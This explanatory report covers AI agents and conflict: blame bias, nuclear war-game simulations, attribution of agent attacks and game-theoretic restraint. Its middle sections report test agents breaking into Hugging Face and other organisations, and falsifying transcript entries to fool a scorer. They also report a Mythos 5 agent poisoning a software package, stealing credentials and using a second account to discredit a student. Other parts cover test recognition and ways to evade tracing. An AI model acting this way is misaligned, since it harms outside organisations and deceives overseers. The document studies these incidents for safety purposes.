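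Li and colleagues also trained a small model to correct the bias by writing down the explanation its role suggests, arguing against it, and then reconciling the two using the evidence. They tested it on tasks where they could check the cause of a failure. If the agent had not received the documents it needed, the cause was external. If it had and still answered wrongly, the agent was at fault. On questions about financial reports, the trained model changed its verdict with its role in 12.4% of cases, compared with 18.1% for the best of three larger models without the training. On database questions the gap was much smaller, at 21.9% compared with 25.0%. The prompts told the larger models to act as a defensive worker or a critical reviewer, so part of their bias may have come from following instructions.

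An agent that seems to be making an excuse may instead be answering out of habit. Arslan (2026), in *Audit Without Verification*, ran a simulated supply chain of six agents and found that they constantly named the first step as the source of a fault. An agent further down the chain that does this will appear to be protecting itself, even if its own role has no effect on its answer.

In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) studied agents that had helped cause the outcome they were judging. Pairs of agents running on Llama-3.3-70B each chose how much danger to accept for a larger reward, and the midpoint of their choices determined the outcome for both. Each agent then divided the credit or blame between itself and its partner. The agents took more credit for successes than blame for failures, but the difference was only 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared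 with 0.081 for people.

An agent's bias in assigning blame did not predict how far it accommodated its partner, once the researchers controlled for the distance between the two partners' choices. People also responded when a partner had just moved towards them, but the agents showed no detectable reciprocity. The study tested only one model, so we can't say how general this is. Still, it is a reason to doubt that we can predict whom an agent will retaliate against by asking whom it blames.

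### Do models assume malice?

In at least one setting, models attribute malice less often than people do. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, gave Gemma 4 12B, a small open model, a story about an insurance employee who learns that colleagues have misled customers. Depending on the version, he keeps quiet or reports them to the company, the regulator or a newspaper. In an earlier study, people who read the same story suggested in 8.5% to 16.3% of their answers that he wanted to harm or embarrass his colleagues. Such motives appeared in at most 1% of the model's answers.

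When the researchers added a sentence giving the employee a grudge, the model named a malicious motive in 55% to 93% of its answers. The share stayed at 7% or less when they instead added an irrelevant sentence about moving an armchair.

Larger models share the charitable tendency. Four Claude models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, rated a doctor who reported a colleague's fraud as less malicious than people did. The models were probably not just being polite, because Wu and Shi found little sign in Gemma's internal activity of suspicion that was missing from its answers.

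These findings may be compatible with the fight over the backend. A whistleblower does something creditable, and the model judging him has nothing at stake. The backend agents, by contrast, were losing their own work to someone who wanted the same server, and that competition could have had the same effect as the grudge. If so, telling agents in advance that others might have conflicting instructions should make them slower to assume hostility, though nobody has tested this yet.

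### Early simulations of international crises

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, simulated eight rival countries over 14 days, with the same language model leading all eight. Each day, every country could send messages and choose up to three of 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear attack. A separate model, GPT-3.5, then described the consequences. The researchers scored the actions from −2 for peaceful gestures to 60 for nuclear strikes. They ran each of five models ten times in each of three scenarios.

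No model reduced tensions significantly in any scenario. Among the models with safety training, GPT-3.5 escalated most. In the scenario that began without conflict, its average escalation score rose from 10.2 to 26.0. Nuclear strikes made up about 0.2% of its actions, and GPT-4 and Claude 2 never launched one. A version of GPT-4 that had not been trained to follow instructions and avoid harm chose nuclear strikes about 7% of the time.

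Little of this looks like retaliation. GPT-3.5 averaged 20.9 when the simulation began peacefully, 21.9 when it began with an invasion and 17.8 when it began with a cyberattack, and these differences are within the margin of error. Only one of the eight countries was the victim of the invasion or cyberattack, so the average could hide a strong reaction by that country. The models are now several generations old. Rivera and colleagues called the work a proof of concept and warned that the details of the prompts probably affected the results.

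### Accidents in a simulated nuclear crisis

A more recent set of games, in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), included accidents. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in a territorial dispute. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Every turn, both sides simultaneously announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and saw only descriptions of them, without numbers.

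At least one side used nuclear weapons on the battlefield in 95% of games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The other side backed down after only 25% of the 268 nuclear threats and attacks whose effect Payne could observe.

GPT-5.2 was much more restrained in open-ended games than in games with a deadline. It lost all four open-ended games against other models, usually because it stayed restrained while its opponent escalated. It won six of the eight games with a deadline. In the last turn of one, it reasoned that there was "no future turn to recover" and ordered a limited nuclear strike. The theory of repeated games predicts this kind of escalation in a final round. But the deadline may not have been the only cause, because the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, and some described a threat to the country's survival.

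When a model made a move at the nuclear level, the software had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing that move with a more extreme one. The model learned that this was an accident, but its opponent saw only the result. Such accidents happened 46 times, across 18 of the 21 games. The instructions prompted the models to consider telling the other side about an accident, but none did. One Claude model reasoned that its accident might "provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing".

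The opponents took the accidents for deliberate acts. After one of Claude's accidents, GPT-5.2 wrote of its rival's "consistent escalation bias". Payne calls this the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain others' actions by their character and overlook their circumstances.

That diagnosis is only partly convincing, because the opponents had good reason to be suspicious. Payne's figures imply that models went well beyond their announced intentions in roughly 105 of about 650 moves. Even if all 46 accidents were among these, more than half were deliberate. Claude also exceeded its announcement in 70% of its moves in the middle of the scale. By the earlier reasoning about blame, an opponent who had to guess would usually have been right to suspect intent, though not to be certain of it.

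The silence after accidents is more revealing. At Anzio, the Allied commander had nothing to gain from the gas cloud and quickly explained it. In Payne's game, the side that took the more extreme action gained territory, so an accident could help the side that had it. An opponent might also not have believed an explanation from a player that had often misled it, though Payne did not test this.

### Does role-play predict conduct?

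*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) notes that Payne's results produced headlines about "bloodthirsty" AI. Three moves in the tournament reached all-out nuclear war, and the accident rule produced two of them. The critique *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* objects that the totals for each model's behaviour still include those two. Payne's text explains that GPT-5.2 had chosen less extreme actions in both cases, but a reader who sees only the chart would not know this.

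The scenarios also encouraged escalation. In one, the models read that the side that hesitated faced annihilation and that success required "decisive nuclear action". In others, they read that they would lose their allies if they backed down. Payne replies that the models behaved very differently from each other under the same instructions, and that each played both sides. This is a good answer to the claim that the text dictated every move, but it does not show that the same models would behave this way outside the game.

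The scoring is a bigger problem for studying reciprocity, because one side's gain in territory was always the other's loss, even though Payne compares the game to a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Mutual restraint spared each side's forces but brought neither closer to winning, so a model playing only to win had little reason to offer restraint or return it. Restraint did last in one game, where two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns without either using a nuclear weapon. A game between two copies of Claude reached nuclear use by the fourth turn.

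Another weakness of open-ended war games, according to Matlin (2026) in *Position*, is that a model's words can determine both what a country attempts and what then happens in the simulated world. In the games run by Rivera and colleagues, for example, GPT-3.5 narrated the consequences of every move. If the narrator exaggerates the danger, the players will respond to a crisis it has partly invented. Matlin concludes that such games are useful for exposing failures but cannot establish that a model is safe. League and Dawson (2026) ran their own war game between two nuclear-armed AI players and argue in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that nobody yet knows why the models escalate.

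Twenty-one games in one format are also weak evidence of a stable character, given what Ye and colleagues found about prompt layout. Payne told Axios, in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), that the results matter because models already advise human strategists, though he does not expect anyone to give a chatbot control of nuclear missiles.

The fight over the backend is less open to these objections. Nobody asked the agents to play a hostile leader or told them they had rivals. They used ordinary programming tools on working machines, and they invented both the enemy and the sabotage. They may still have suspected a test, and it is unclear whether that would have made them more or less careful.

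## Can a harmful act by an AI agent be traced to its source?

To blame someone for an AI agent's harmful act, a victim has to find out which running copy acted, which model it used, which operator deployed it and whether anyone intended the harm. Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others. Evidence that an attacker used a popular commercial model would leave all of that model's customers under suspicion, and proof that a company ran the agent would not show that the company intended the attack. Deterrence depends mostly on finding the operator, since a copy that has finished its task loses nothing if it is punished.

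### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well an agent can attack software. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet during the test, but they reached it and looked for information that would help them pass.

Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion by 13 July. Three days later, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported more than 17,000 logged events and described the intruder as an autonomous system of AI agents, apparently built on software for security research. The company did not know which model the agents used. It could have been a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed, or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The company alerted law enforcement and named no suspect.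 In an interview published as CBS News' *Transcript* (2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said a cyberattack makes people think of nation states and hacker groups, not of a company like OpenAI.

OpenAI discovered its own part on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face's announcement. The table mostly follows OpenAI's technical report.

| July 2026 | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
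| 11–13 | Detects and stops the intrusion | Does not know that its agents are involved |
| 16 | Announces that unknown AI agents attacked it | |
| 17 | | Asks, as a customer, whether the attack affected its own data |
| 19 | | Receives an alert about odd behaviour in a test, with no apparent link to Hugging Face |
| 20 | Confirms that it has already replaced two of the stolen credentials OpenAI found | Finds Hugging Face credentials in an outside storage account that its agents had used |
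| 21 | | Publicly names its own models |

On 20 July Hugging Face also reported that its investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account. None of these clues was conclusive alone. Some of the credentials the agents used had been exposed on the internet, and an attacker can plant a server name. But a forger would have had to place matching evidence in both companies' records.

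Accounts of the discovery differ in emphasis. When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed its role, it credited its own security team with finding the activity. CTech's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face*, which relays reporting by Reuters, says OpenAI realised its agent was responsible only after Hugging Face's announcement. OpenAI told Reuters that the story contained several inaccuracies but did not specify them. The technical report largely reconciles the two versions, stating that OpenAI learned from its own alert that agents were misbehaving and found out whom they had attacked through the comparison with Hugging Face.

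OpenAI could have started looking earlier. On 27 June, after an alert, its staff traced scans of its internal network to agents in an ExploitGym test within its own systems. The staff did not see what the scanning might lead to, and those on call advised that the test could continue.

In this case the operator investigated, contacted the victim and admitted responsibility, but a rival might not. Security expert Bruce Schneier argues in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that the same intrusion by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. An operator that expected sanctions or retaliation would have had good reason to keep quiet, leaving Hugging Face with a few suggestive clues.

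Some victims do not notice that they have been attacked. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations, in incidents going back to April. Anthropic found all three incidents by the day after it started looking. The two organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

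### Which copies acted, and on which model?

Identifying the operator did not establish which agents were responsible, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them. The evaluation group METR investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these joined the attack. One agent found working credentials and posted them for others to use, and a few agents handed out assignments. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that originated with a single coordinator. A list of the agents that entered Hugging Face's systems could therefore omit others that had helped to direct them.

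METR's investigators had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning, which is far more evidence than a victim would normally see. But in at least 96 of them, agents had falsified entries so that the record showed a different command from the one that had run. The falsifications METR found were small tests, meant to fool the program that scored the agents rather than a human investigator, and the transcripts still showed the agents preparing the deception. However, METR relied on AI models to search the transcripts, and those models missed some of the falsified entries.

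OpenAI had given many of the copies the same login for an internal service, so an entry under that login was not enough to identify the copy behind it. OpenAI removed the shared login from new research work in early July, after agents had taken over the service but before the attack on Hugging Face.

An internal OpenAI research model carried out most of the attack, and copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells, carried out the rest. Even if Hugging Face had recognised GPT-5.6 Sol, the operator could have been any of OpenAI's customers. Recognising the internal model would have pointed directly to OpenAI, but outsiders had no sample of it to compare with the attack.

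Online accounts are also poor evidence of which copy acted. In July the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 when its monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff found that an agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project. A student, Sinan Can Demir, had warned the project's maintainer, and the agent had used a second account to discredit Demir, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. To the maintainer, one agent would have looked like two people. Several agents could also look like one, because some copies of Mythos 5 used accounts that other copies had created, as Anderson notes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*.

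Researchers have built benchmarks for a simpler version of this problem, in which a team of agents fails at a task and an AI model reads the log to find which agent was at fault. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), Zhang, Yin and colleagues collected failures from 127 multi-agent systems and had people mark the agent and the step responsible. The best method for finding the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best method for finding the step was right 14.2% of the time. Current models are much stronger and may well do better. But these logs were complete and accurate, and the agents were not trying to hide anything. An AI investigator can also be biased towards one suspect, like the agents in Arslan's supply chain, which kept blaming the first step.

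### Did anyone intend the harm?

Neither company thinks OpenAI wanted the attack. On the day OpenAI disclosed its role, Delangue said he strongly believed there had been "no malicious intent" on its part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

The agents' own intentions are harder to describe. In *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, Forlini (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical account. Carreira concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", because whenever it sent a destructive command to the company's cloud systems, it asked them only to simulate the result. Forlini suggests that the models may not have thought of their work as cheating.

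The private reasoning that METR read contradicts this suggestion. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, and joined because they wanted to help their peers find a way to cheat. METR also thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, whereas both companies had at first described an attempt to steal the answers. The agents acted without their operator's approval and had no apparent wish to hurt Hugging Face. Hugging Face could infer from its own logs that they had avoided some kinds of damage, but only OpenAI had the reasoning that showed they knew the attack was wrong.

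The agents in Anthropic's incidents made a different mistake. They took real systems for part of an exercise because their instructions described a simulation with no internet access. In one case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. One of them belonged to a security company, whose credentials the agent then stole and used. The agent had not known that the company existed, but a company that discovered such a theft would have good reason to think that someone had targeted it.

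In all four runs that affected another of the organisations, an older model, Opus 4.7, realised that its target was real and continued anyway, so ignorance does not excuse what it did there. Anthropic later put two newer models through a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. They did harmful things less often, and only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They were right, so the result is weak evidence of what they would do in a real system.

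Delangue wants companies to publish what their engineers asked an agent to do and the steps it then took. These records would help distinguish a bad instruction from an agent's own bad decision. They would be less useful if the operator wanted the harm and had time to edit the records.

### Can an AI agent pass for a known attacker?

Investigators often recognise a hacking group by its habits, such as the tools it prefers and how it moves through a network. MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, publishes a catalogue of these habits for well-known groups, and an AI agent could use it to imitate one of them.

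Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic APTs*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 the profiles of five hacking groups linked to Russia, China and North Korea. ("APT" stands for advanced persistent threat, the security industry's term for a skilled and patient attacker.) In each of 20 experiments, an agent with one of these profiles attacked a simulated network that another AI agent was defending. All ten attacks on a company network succeeded, and all ten on a military network failed or ended in stalemate. In the successful attacks, 55% to 80% of the techniques the agent used appeared in the documented profile of the group it was imitating.

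The researchers' evidence supports a narrower claim than their conclusion, which is that individuals can now operate like state-backed groups and that this fundamentally undermines attribution by habits and tools. They built each agent's instructions from the same catalogue pages they used to score it, so the score partly measures how well the model followed instructions. If an agent used 20 techniques, a 70% match would mean that 14 of them appeared in the imitated group's profile. But hacking groups share many techniques, so the same 20 might match another group's profile almost as well. To tell whether an imitation would fool anyone, we would need to know which group an experienced analyst would name.

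Even a perfect imitation of habits would leave other evidence. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that V suspects X, Y and Z equally, and that an attack by X leaves X's usual traces with probability 0.8. Now let AI tools enable both Y and Z to produce those traces with probability 0.7. The traces raise V's confidence in X's guilt only to

0.8/(0.8 + 0.7 + 0.7) ≈ 0.36,

barely above the one third it started with. Attribution by habits has collapsed. But if V also has the informant from that example, who names the real attacker with probability 0.8 and each of the others with probability 0.1, and the informant names X, V's confidence becomes

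(0.8 × 0.8)/(0.8 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 0.82.

That is well above the two-thirds threshold for retaliation used there. In the Hugging Face case, stolen credentials, a server name and a storage account connected the attack to OpenAI. The agents' style was not part of the reported evidence.

In eight of the ten successful attacks, the agents took control of the same piece of the defender's security software, although no profile told them to. A habit that persists under different disguises could help investigators identify which model an attacker used. Researchers would first have to check that other models don't do the same.

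AI does more to weaken evidence about ability, such as the rare skills that narrowed the list of suspects for Stuxnet. If an agent can supply those skills, more people become plausible suspects. The ten failures on the military network suggest that Opus 4.6 could not yet supply all of them, but stronger models have come out since.

Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, a company that supplies AI security tools to governments and other defenders, and one works for the firm that provided the simulated networks. Both companies could benefit if customers believed that older defences no longer worked. This does not make the measurements wrong, but it is a reason to judge them separately from the claim of "collapse" in the paper's title.

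### Searching the model vendor's logs

Most capable agents send everything they read to a model on a vendor's computers, and the vendor records each request under a customer's account. The victim of an attack can't see which account was behind it, and the vendor, which has that record, doesn't see the attack. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to link the attack to the account.

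A trusted authority, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, places a distinctive signal, called a canary, in something the agent is about to read and records when the agent reads it. The authority then asks AI vendors to search their logs for the signal within a short period around that time. A vendor that finds a match can warn or suspend the customer, or identify the account to the authority if the law allows. Other customers' conversations stay with the vendor.

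The simplest canary is an unusual string, such as a made-up reference code in a message to customer support. It works well if the operator is not trying to hide, but an operator can destroy it by rewriting all incoming text before passing it to the model. To trace such operators, Chocron and colleagues use properties that survive rewriting, such as a caller's mood and topic or a web page's layout and purpose. Each property is common, so the authority secretly picks several and the vendor looks for sessions that contain most of them.

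The authority has to decide how many matches to require. Suppose it picks 5 properties from a list of 30, each property occurs independently in 10% of ordinary sessions, and the vendor detects every one correctly. Suppose also that the operator knows the list but not which 5 the authority picked, and removes 10 of the 30 from everything its agent reads.

| Matches required | Innocent sessions flagged per 100,000 | Chance that the operator escapes |
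|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 89% |
| 4 of 5 | 46 | 55% |
| 3 of 5 | 856 | 19% |

A looser rule catches more evasive operators but flags many more innocent customers. Under the protocol, evasion also hurts the agent's performance, because the authority chooses properties that the agent needs for its task. For example, an agent that never learns whether a caller is angry will be worse at manipulating the caller.

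Chocron and colleagues tested the method on 200,000 simulated conversations, real web pages, and a hacking agent that attempted 15 challenges. They report detecting simple strings almost perfectly when the operator was not evading them, and found that the subtler signals remained detectable after deliberate rewriting.

The protocol does not cover agents that run entirely on the operator's own hardware, because no outside vendor has a log to search. This is its largest gap, and it will grow as open-weight models improve. Hugging Face used an open-weight model to analyse the attack because commercial models had blocked much of that work as dangerous. An attacker can also use one to avoid leaving records with a vendor.

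Tracing is also harder when the vendor is the operator. OpenAI's agents ran on its own models in its own tests, so a request from Hugging Face would have worked only if OpenAI had searched its internal runs as well as its customers' sessions. Chocron and colleagues assume that the vendor searches honestly. That assumption is weakest when the rivals are two AI developers and one has to report its own agent.

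The authority must also predict what the agent will read next, which is easier during a long harassment campaign than after a single break-in. Sometimes the victim can instead use unique text that the agent has already taken. The stolen credentials served a similar purpose in the Hugging Face case, since both companies could recognise them. But agents that share what they find would spread the text to many sessions, including some that never touched the victim. Investigators could use the log to find which sessions had read the text, but would still have to work out which one stole it.

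A successful search can identify the session, the model and the account, but not the intent. An account does not always identify a person, since criminals can steal accounts or open them under false names.

### Giving agents identities in advance

Operators could also label their agents before anything goes wrong. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan and colleagues proposed giving each running instance of an AI system an identifier linked to information that others could look up. A website could then tell two copies of the same model apart and find out whom to contact about either one.

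In 2025 OpenAI began adding cryptographic signatures to the web requests of its ChatGPT agent, so that websites could check that a visit came from the agent. Such a signature identifies the company and the product, but not necessarily the customer or the copy of the agent. Signing is also voluntary. Chocron and colleagues point out that, as of July 2026, Hugging Face had no standard way to identify OpenAI from the attack traffic.

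Signatures protect well-behaved agents from impersonation better than they expose attackers. A forger without an agent's secret key cannot sign as that agent, which makes one kind of false flag harder. But an attacker can leave its requests unsigned, and as long as most agents on the internet do the same, a missing signature is not suspicious.

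## Which features of AI agents strengthen or weaken restraint?

The companies that run AI agents usually expect to deal with the same rivals for years, but a single agent may run for only one task. Its operator can then delete it, reset it or replace it with a newer model. Reciprocity only restrains players who expect to meet again, so an agent has more reason to show restraint if it considers its operator's future dealings rather than only its own.

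### Whose future counts?

Suppose the rival plays tit for tat, so that with the usual payoffs restraint requires a discount factor of at least 2/3. Let δ be the operator's discount factor and c the probability that the same agent is still running in the next round. Let w, between 0 and 1, be the weight the agent gives to what happens to its operator once it is gone. The agent then chooses as if its discount factor were

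δ(c + (1 − c)w).

If the agent fully adopts its operator's interest, w is 1 and the expression equals δ. If it ignores everything after its own run, w is 0 and the expression equals δc. With δ at 0.9 and an even chance that the operator replaces the agent before the next round, δc is 0.45, so the agent will defect even though its operator would want it to hold back. To prevent this, w must be at least 0.48, or 0.74 for an agent that runs only once.

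*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) describes an agent as acting for a particular person or organisation, which suggests that the agent should consider its operator's future dealings. But instructions often cover only the current task, and an agent can't consider future dealings it doesn't know about. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, always defected in the last round of Affonso's games, so an operator using such a model would have to tell it that the relationship continues after the task ends.

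The rival must also hold the operator responsible for what earlier agents did. New agents would need handover notes, like the briefings that kept trench truces going when one battalion replaced another.

An agent that serves its operator faithfully will not always show restraint. A company about to go bankrupt has little to lose from later retaliation, so an agent that shares its interests will defect.

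### Copies and new names

An operator can give an agent a new name or run many copies under different names. Anthropic observes that agents enter the market with "no reputation to lose".

A tit-for-tat player cooperates with every newcomer, so an agent that defects and then changes its name before each new round scores 5 points every time. If the agent loses f points for each new name, this strategy beats cooperating unless δf is at least 2. With δ at 0.8, the agent would have to lose at least 2.5 points per name, which is more than it gains from a defection, but many online accounts are free.

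The rival can protect itself by defecting against every newcomer for one round. A newcomer who cooperates in that round gets 0 points instead of 3. This is the same loss that tit for tat imposes on an offender, so changing names no longer helps. But honest newcomers lose 3 points too. If two players who are new to each other both follow this rule, they defect in the first round and then keep copying each other's defection.

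Copies of an agent can also exploit forgiveness. If victims let a first defection pass, as many of Fudenberg and colleagues' volunteers did, an operator with a hundred accounts could defect once from each without being punished. To prevent this, victims must count offences by operator, which requires the kind of agent identifiers discussed in the previous section.

Victims could also warn each other. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, describe a model by Moon and Conitzer in which players on a social network hear about defections against others and may punish the defectors too. This gives everyone a stronger reason to cooperate. But as conditions in the model gradually worsened, the largest group that could sustain cooperation shrank suddenly from all the players to none.

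### Exact records and lost memories

An agent can log every move exactly. If both sides share the log, they can agree on who broke the rules first, as contrite tit for tat requires. Separate logs are less helpful, because if one side misreads a move, its log preserves the mistake. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, a long memory of this kind can keep two peaceful groups in conflict permanently.

Agents can also forget past events, because a language model can work with only a limited amount of text at once. As an agent nears that limit, its software may replace older text with a summary. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a business simulation in which Claude Opus 4.8 did worse when set to reason at greater length. The longer reasoning filled its memory faster and more than doubled the number of summaries, and Andon Labs suspects the agent was losing track of earlier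 events. If a summary includes a rival's attack but omits its apology, the agent may retaliate even though the rival has already made amends.

### Retaliation at machine speed

In the "flash crash" of 2010, the Dow Jones share index fell by about 9% in a very short time, and Conitzer and Oesterheld note that trading algorithms played a major role. AI agents can overwhelm a system before anyone steps in. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity. When they had no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

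In theory, speed should make restraint easier. When the next round is only a second away, it is worth almost as much as this one, so δ is close to 1 unless contact is likely to end. But this helps only if the victim notices the harm just as quickly.

Suppose two agents move once a second and one defects for an hour before the other notices. The offender gains 2 points in each of the 3,600 rounds, or 7,200 in total, and the victim loses 10,800. If the offender then accepts punishment without defecting in return, it loses 3 points a round, so the victim must retaliate for 2,400 rounds, or 40 minutes, to cancel the gain. At any speed, the punishment must last two thirds as long as the undetected offence. Speed alone therefore does not ruin deterrence, but it greatly increases the harm done before the victim notices.

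Losses from accidental feuds also build up faster when agents act quickly. After one mistake, two tit-for-tat agents each lose an average of half a point a round, or 1,800 points an hour at one move a second. Two agents retaliating every second would play about 600,000 rounds in a week, which is how long it took to trace the Hugging Face intrusion to OpenAI.

### Programs that read each other

Software can, in principle, show a rival the code that will choose its next move, whereas human enemies can't inspect each other's minds to check whether a promise is sincere. In a program game, each player submits a program instead of a move, and each program receives the other's code before deciding whether to cooperate. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) cites theoretical work on such programs from as early as 1984. Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium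 in 2004 as a pair of programs where neither player can do better by submitting a different one.

In a single prisoner's dilemma, each player can choose one of three programs. One always cooperates and one always defects. The third, "copies only", cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. Player A's payoff comes first.

| | B: always cooperate | B: always defect | B: copies only |
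|---|---|---|---|
| **A: always cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 0, 5 |
| **A: always defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **A: copies only** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

If both players submit "copies only", each gets 3 points. A player who switches to "always defect" gets 1, and one who switches to "always cooperate" gets 0, so neither has a reason to switch. The players can therefore cooperate even though they meet only once, and the discount factor doesn't matter. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium.

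"Copies only" is fragile because it compares text. One extra space makes two otherwise identical programs defect against each other. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that AI systems built for different organisations may have to contain very different code.

One solution is to simulate the other program. εGroundedFairBot, which Oesterheld proposed in 2019, cooperates immediately with a small probability ε, such as 1%. Otherwise it runs the other program against itself and copies the result. When two of these programs meet, each simulation can start another, but if ε is 1%, the chain ends after about 100 steps on average, because one of them cooperates without simulating. Each earlier simulation copies that cooperation, so both players cooperate. A player who submits "always defect" against this program gets 5 points 1% of the time and 1 point otherwise, an average of 1.04. With these payoffs,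 no rival can gain by defecting as long as ε is at most 1/3. Generous tit for tat has the same limit on forgiveness, because ε is likewise a chance of cooperating with a defector.

Other programs, such as DupocBot (short for "defect unless proof of cooperation"), rely on proof. DupocBot cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof, up to a fixed length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. No rival can exploit it, because it cooperates only when the other program is certain to do so.

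Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, found that some programs that look bound to defect against each other in fact cooperate. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, explain that two DupocBots, each of which cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, cooperate if the permitted proofs are long enough. If a short enough proof of mutual cooperation existed, both programs would find it and cooperate, which would make the proved statement true. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, a system that can prove "if this statement has a proof, it is true" can also prove the statement itself, which here is that both programs cooperate.

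Reading a rival's code does not guarantee a good result, however. CupodBot cooperates unless it can prove that the other program will defect. DupocBot is the same program with "cooperate" and "defect" swapped, so it defects unless it can prove that the other program will cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues proved that DupocBot exploits CupodBot. Because of the swap, the two must make opposite moves. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it defects while CupodBot cooperates and gets 0.

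Language models can now read and write such programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner who always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 84% of the time even after the researchers scrambled every name in the code. Newer models may well do better.

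In a second experiment, agents running on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play for them and could revise these programs after seeing the opponent's previous one. At first, the programs often inspected the opponent's code. Later versions were simpler and relied mostly on the history of play, often resembling tit for tat. When players meet repeatedly, they may be able to learn most of what they need to know from past behaviour.

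### Why neural networks can't make readable promises

Today's AI agents run on neural networks, and nobody can prove from a network's billions of numbers, called weights, whether an agent will cooperate with a particular rival. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes conditional cooperation as hard to achieve with "black-box neural policies". Publishing the weights would not be enough to prove this, because an agent's behaviour also depends on instructions and tools that its operator can change at any time.

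A rival could test the agent instead, but if it sees only how the agent behaves in tests, the operator can use one that behaves differently elsewhere. Duclaux and colleagues studied players who can each replace their program with one that looks the same to the rival but acts differently. They proved that such players can reach only the equilibria of the ordinary game, which in a prisoner's dilemma played once means mutual defection.

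This would require the agent to recognise a test, and models are getting better at that. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 includes results from the UK's AI Security Institute, which asked models to tell real deployment data from synthetic reproductions of the same tasks. Opus 4.8 was right 79% of the time, compared with 68% for Opus 4.7.

An agent could write a short, readable program and let it make the decisions, as the Kimi K2 agents did. The rival would then need proof that the operator could not act outside the program, because a program that controls one account does not stop the operator from attacking through another.

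More openness between agents can also harm outsiders. In simulations by Duclaux and colleagues, programs cooperated more when they had more information about each other. Developers sometimes rely on AI agents to check one another, and the researchers warn that agents that cooperate too well could cover up each other's misconduct.

### When both sides run the same model

If two companies use the same model, each agent's choice is evidence of what the other will do. If the two agents choose alike with probability s, an agent that cooperates can expect 3s points, and one that defects can expect s + 5(1 − s), or 5 − 4s. Cooperating looks better when s is above 5/7, or about 71%.

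Philosophers disagree about whether this is a good reason to cooperate. Evidential decision theorists accept it, but causal decision theorists reject it because one agent's choice does not cause the other's, and defecting brings more points whatever the other agent does.

Similarity can also lead to mutual defection. In Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that had settled on the same strategy all defected at once, which sharply reduced their rewards. Anthropic does not explain why they defected, but each may have chosen the same moment to exploit the others' trust, which would have worked only if one agent had tried it.

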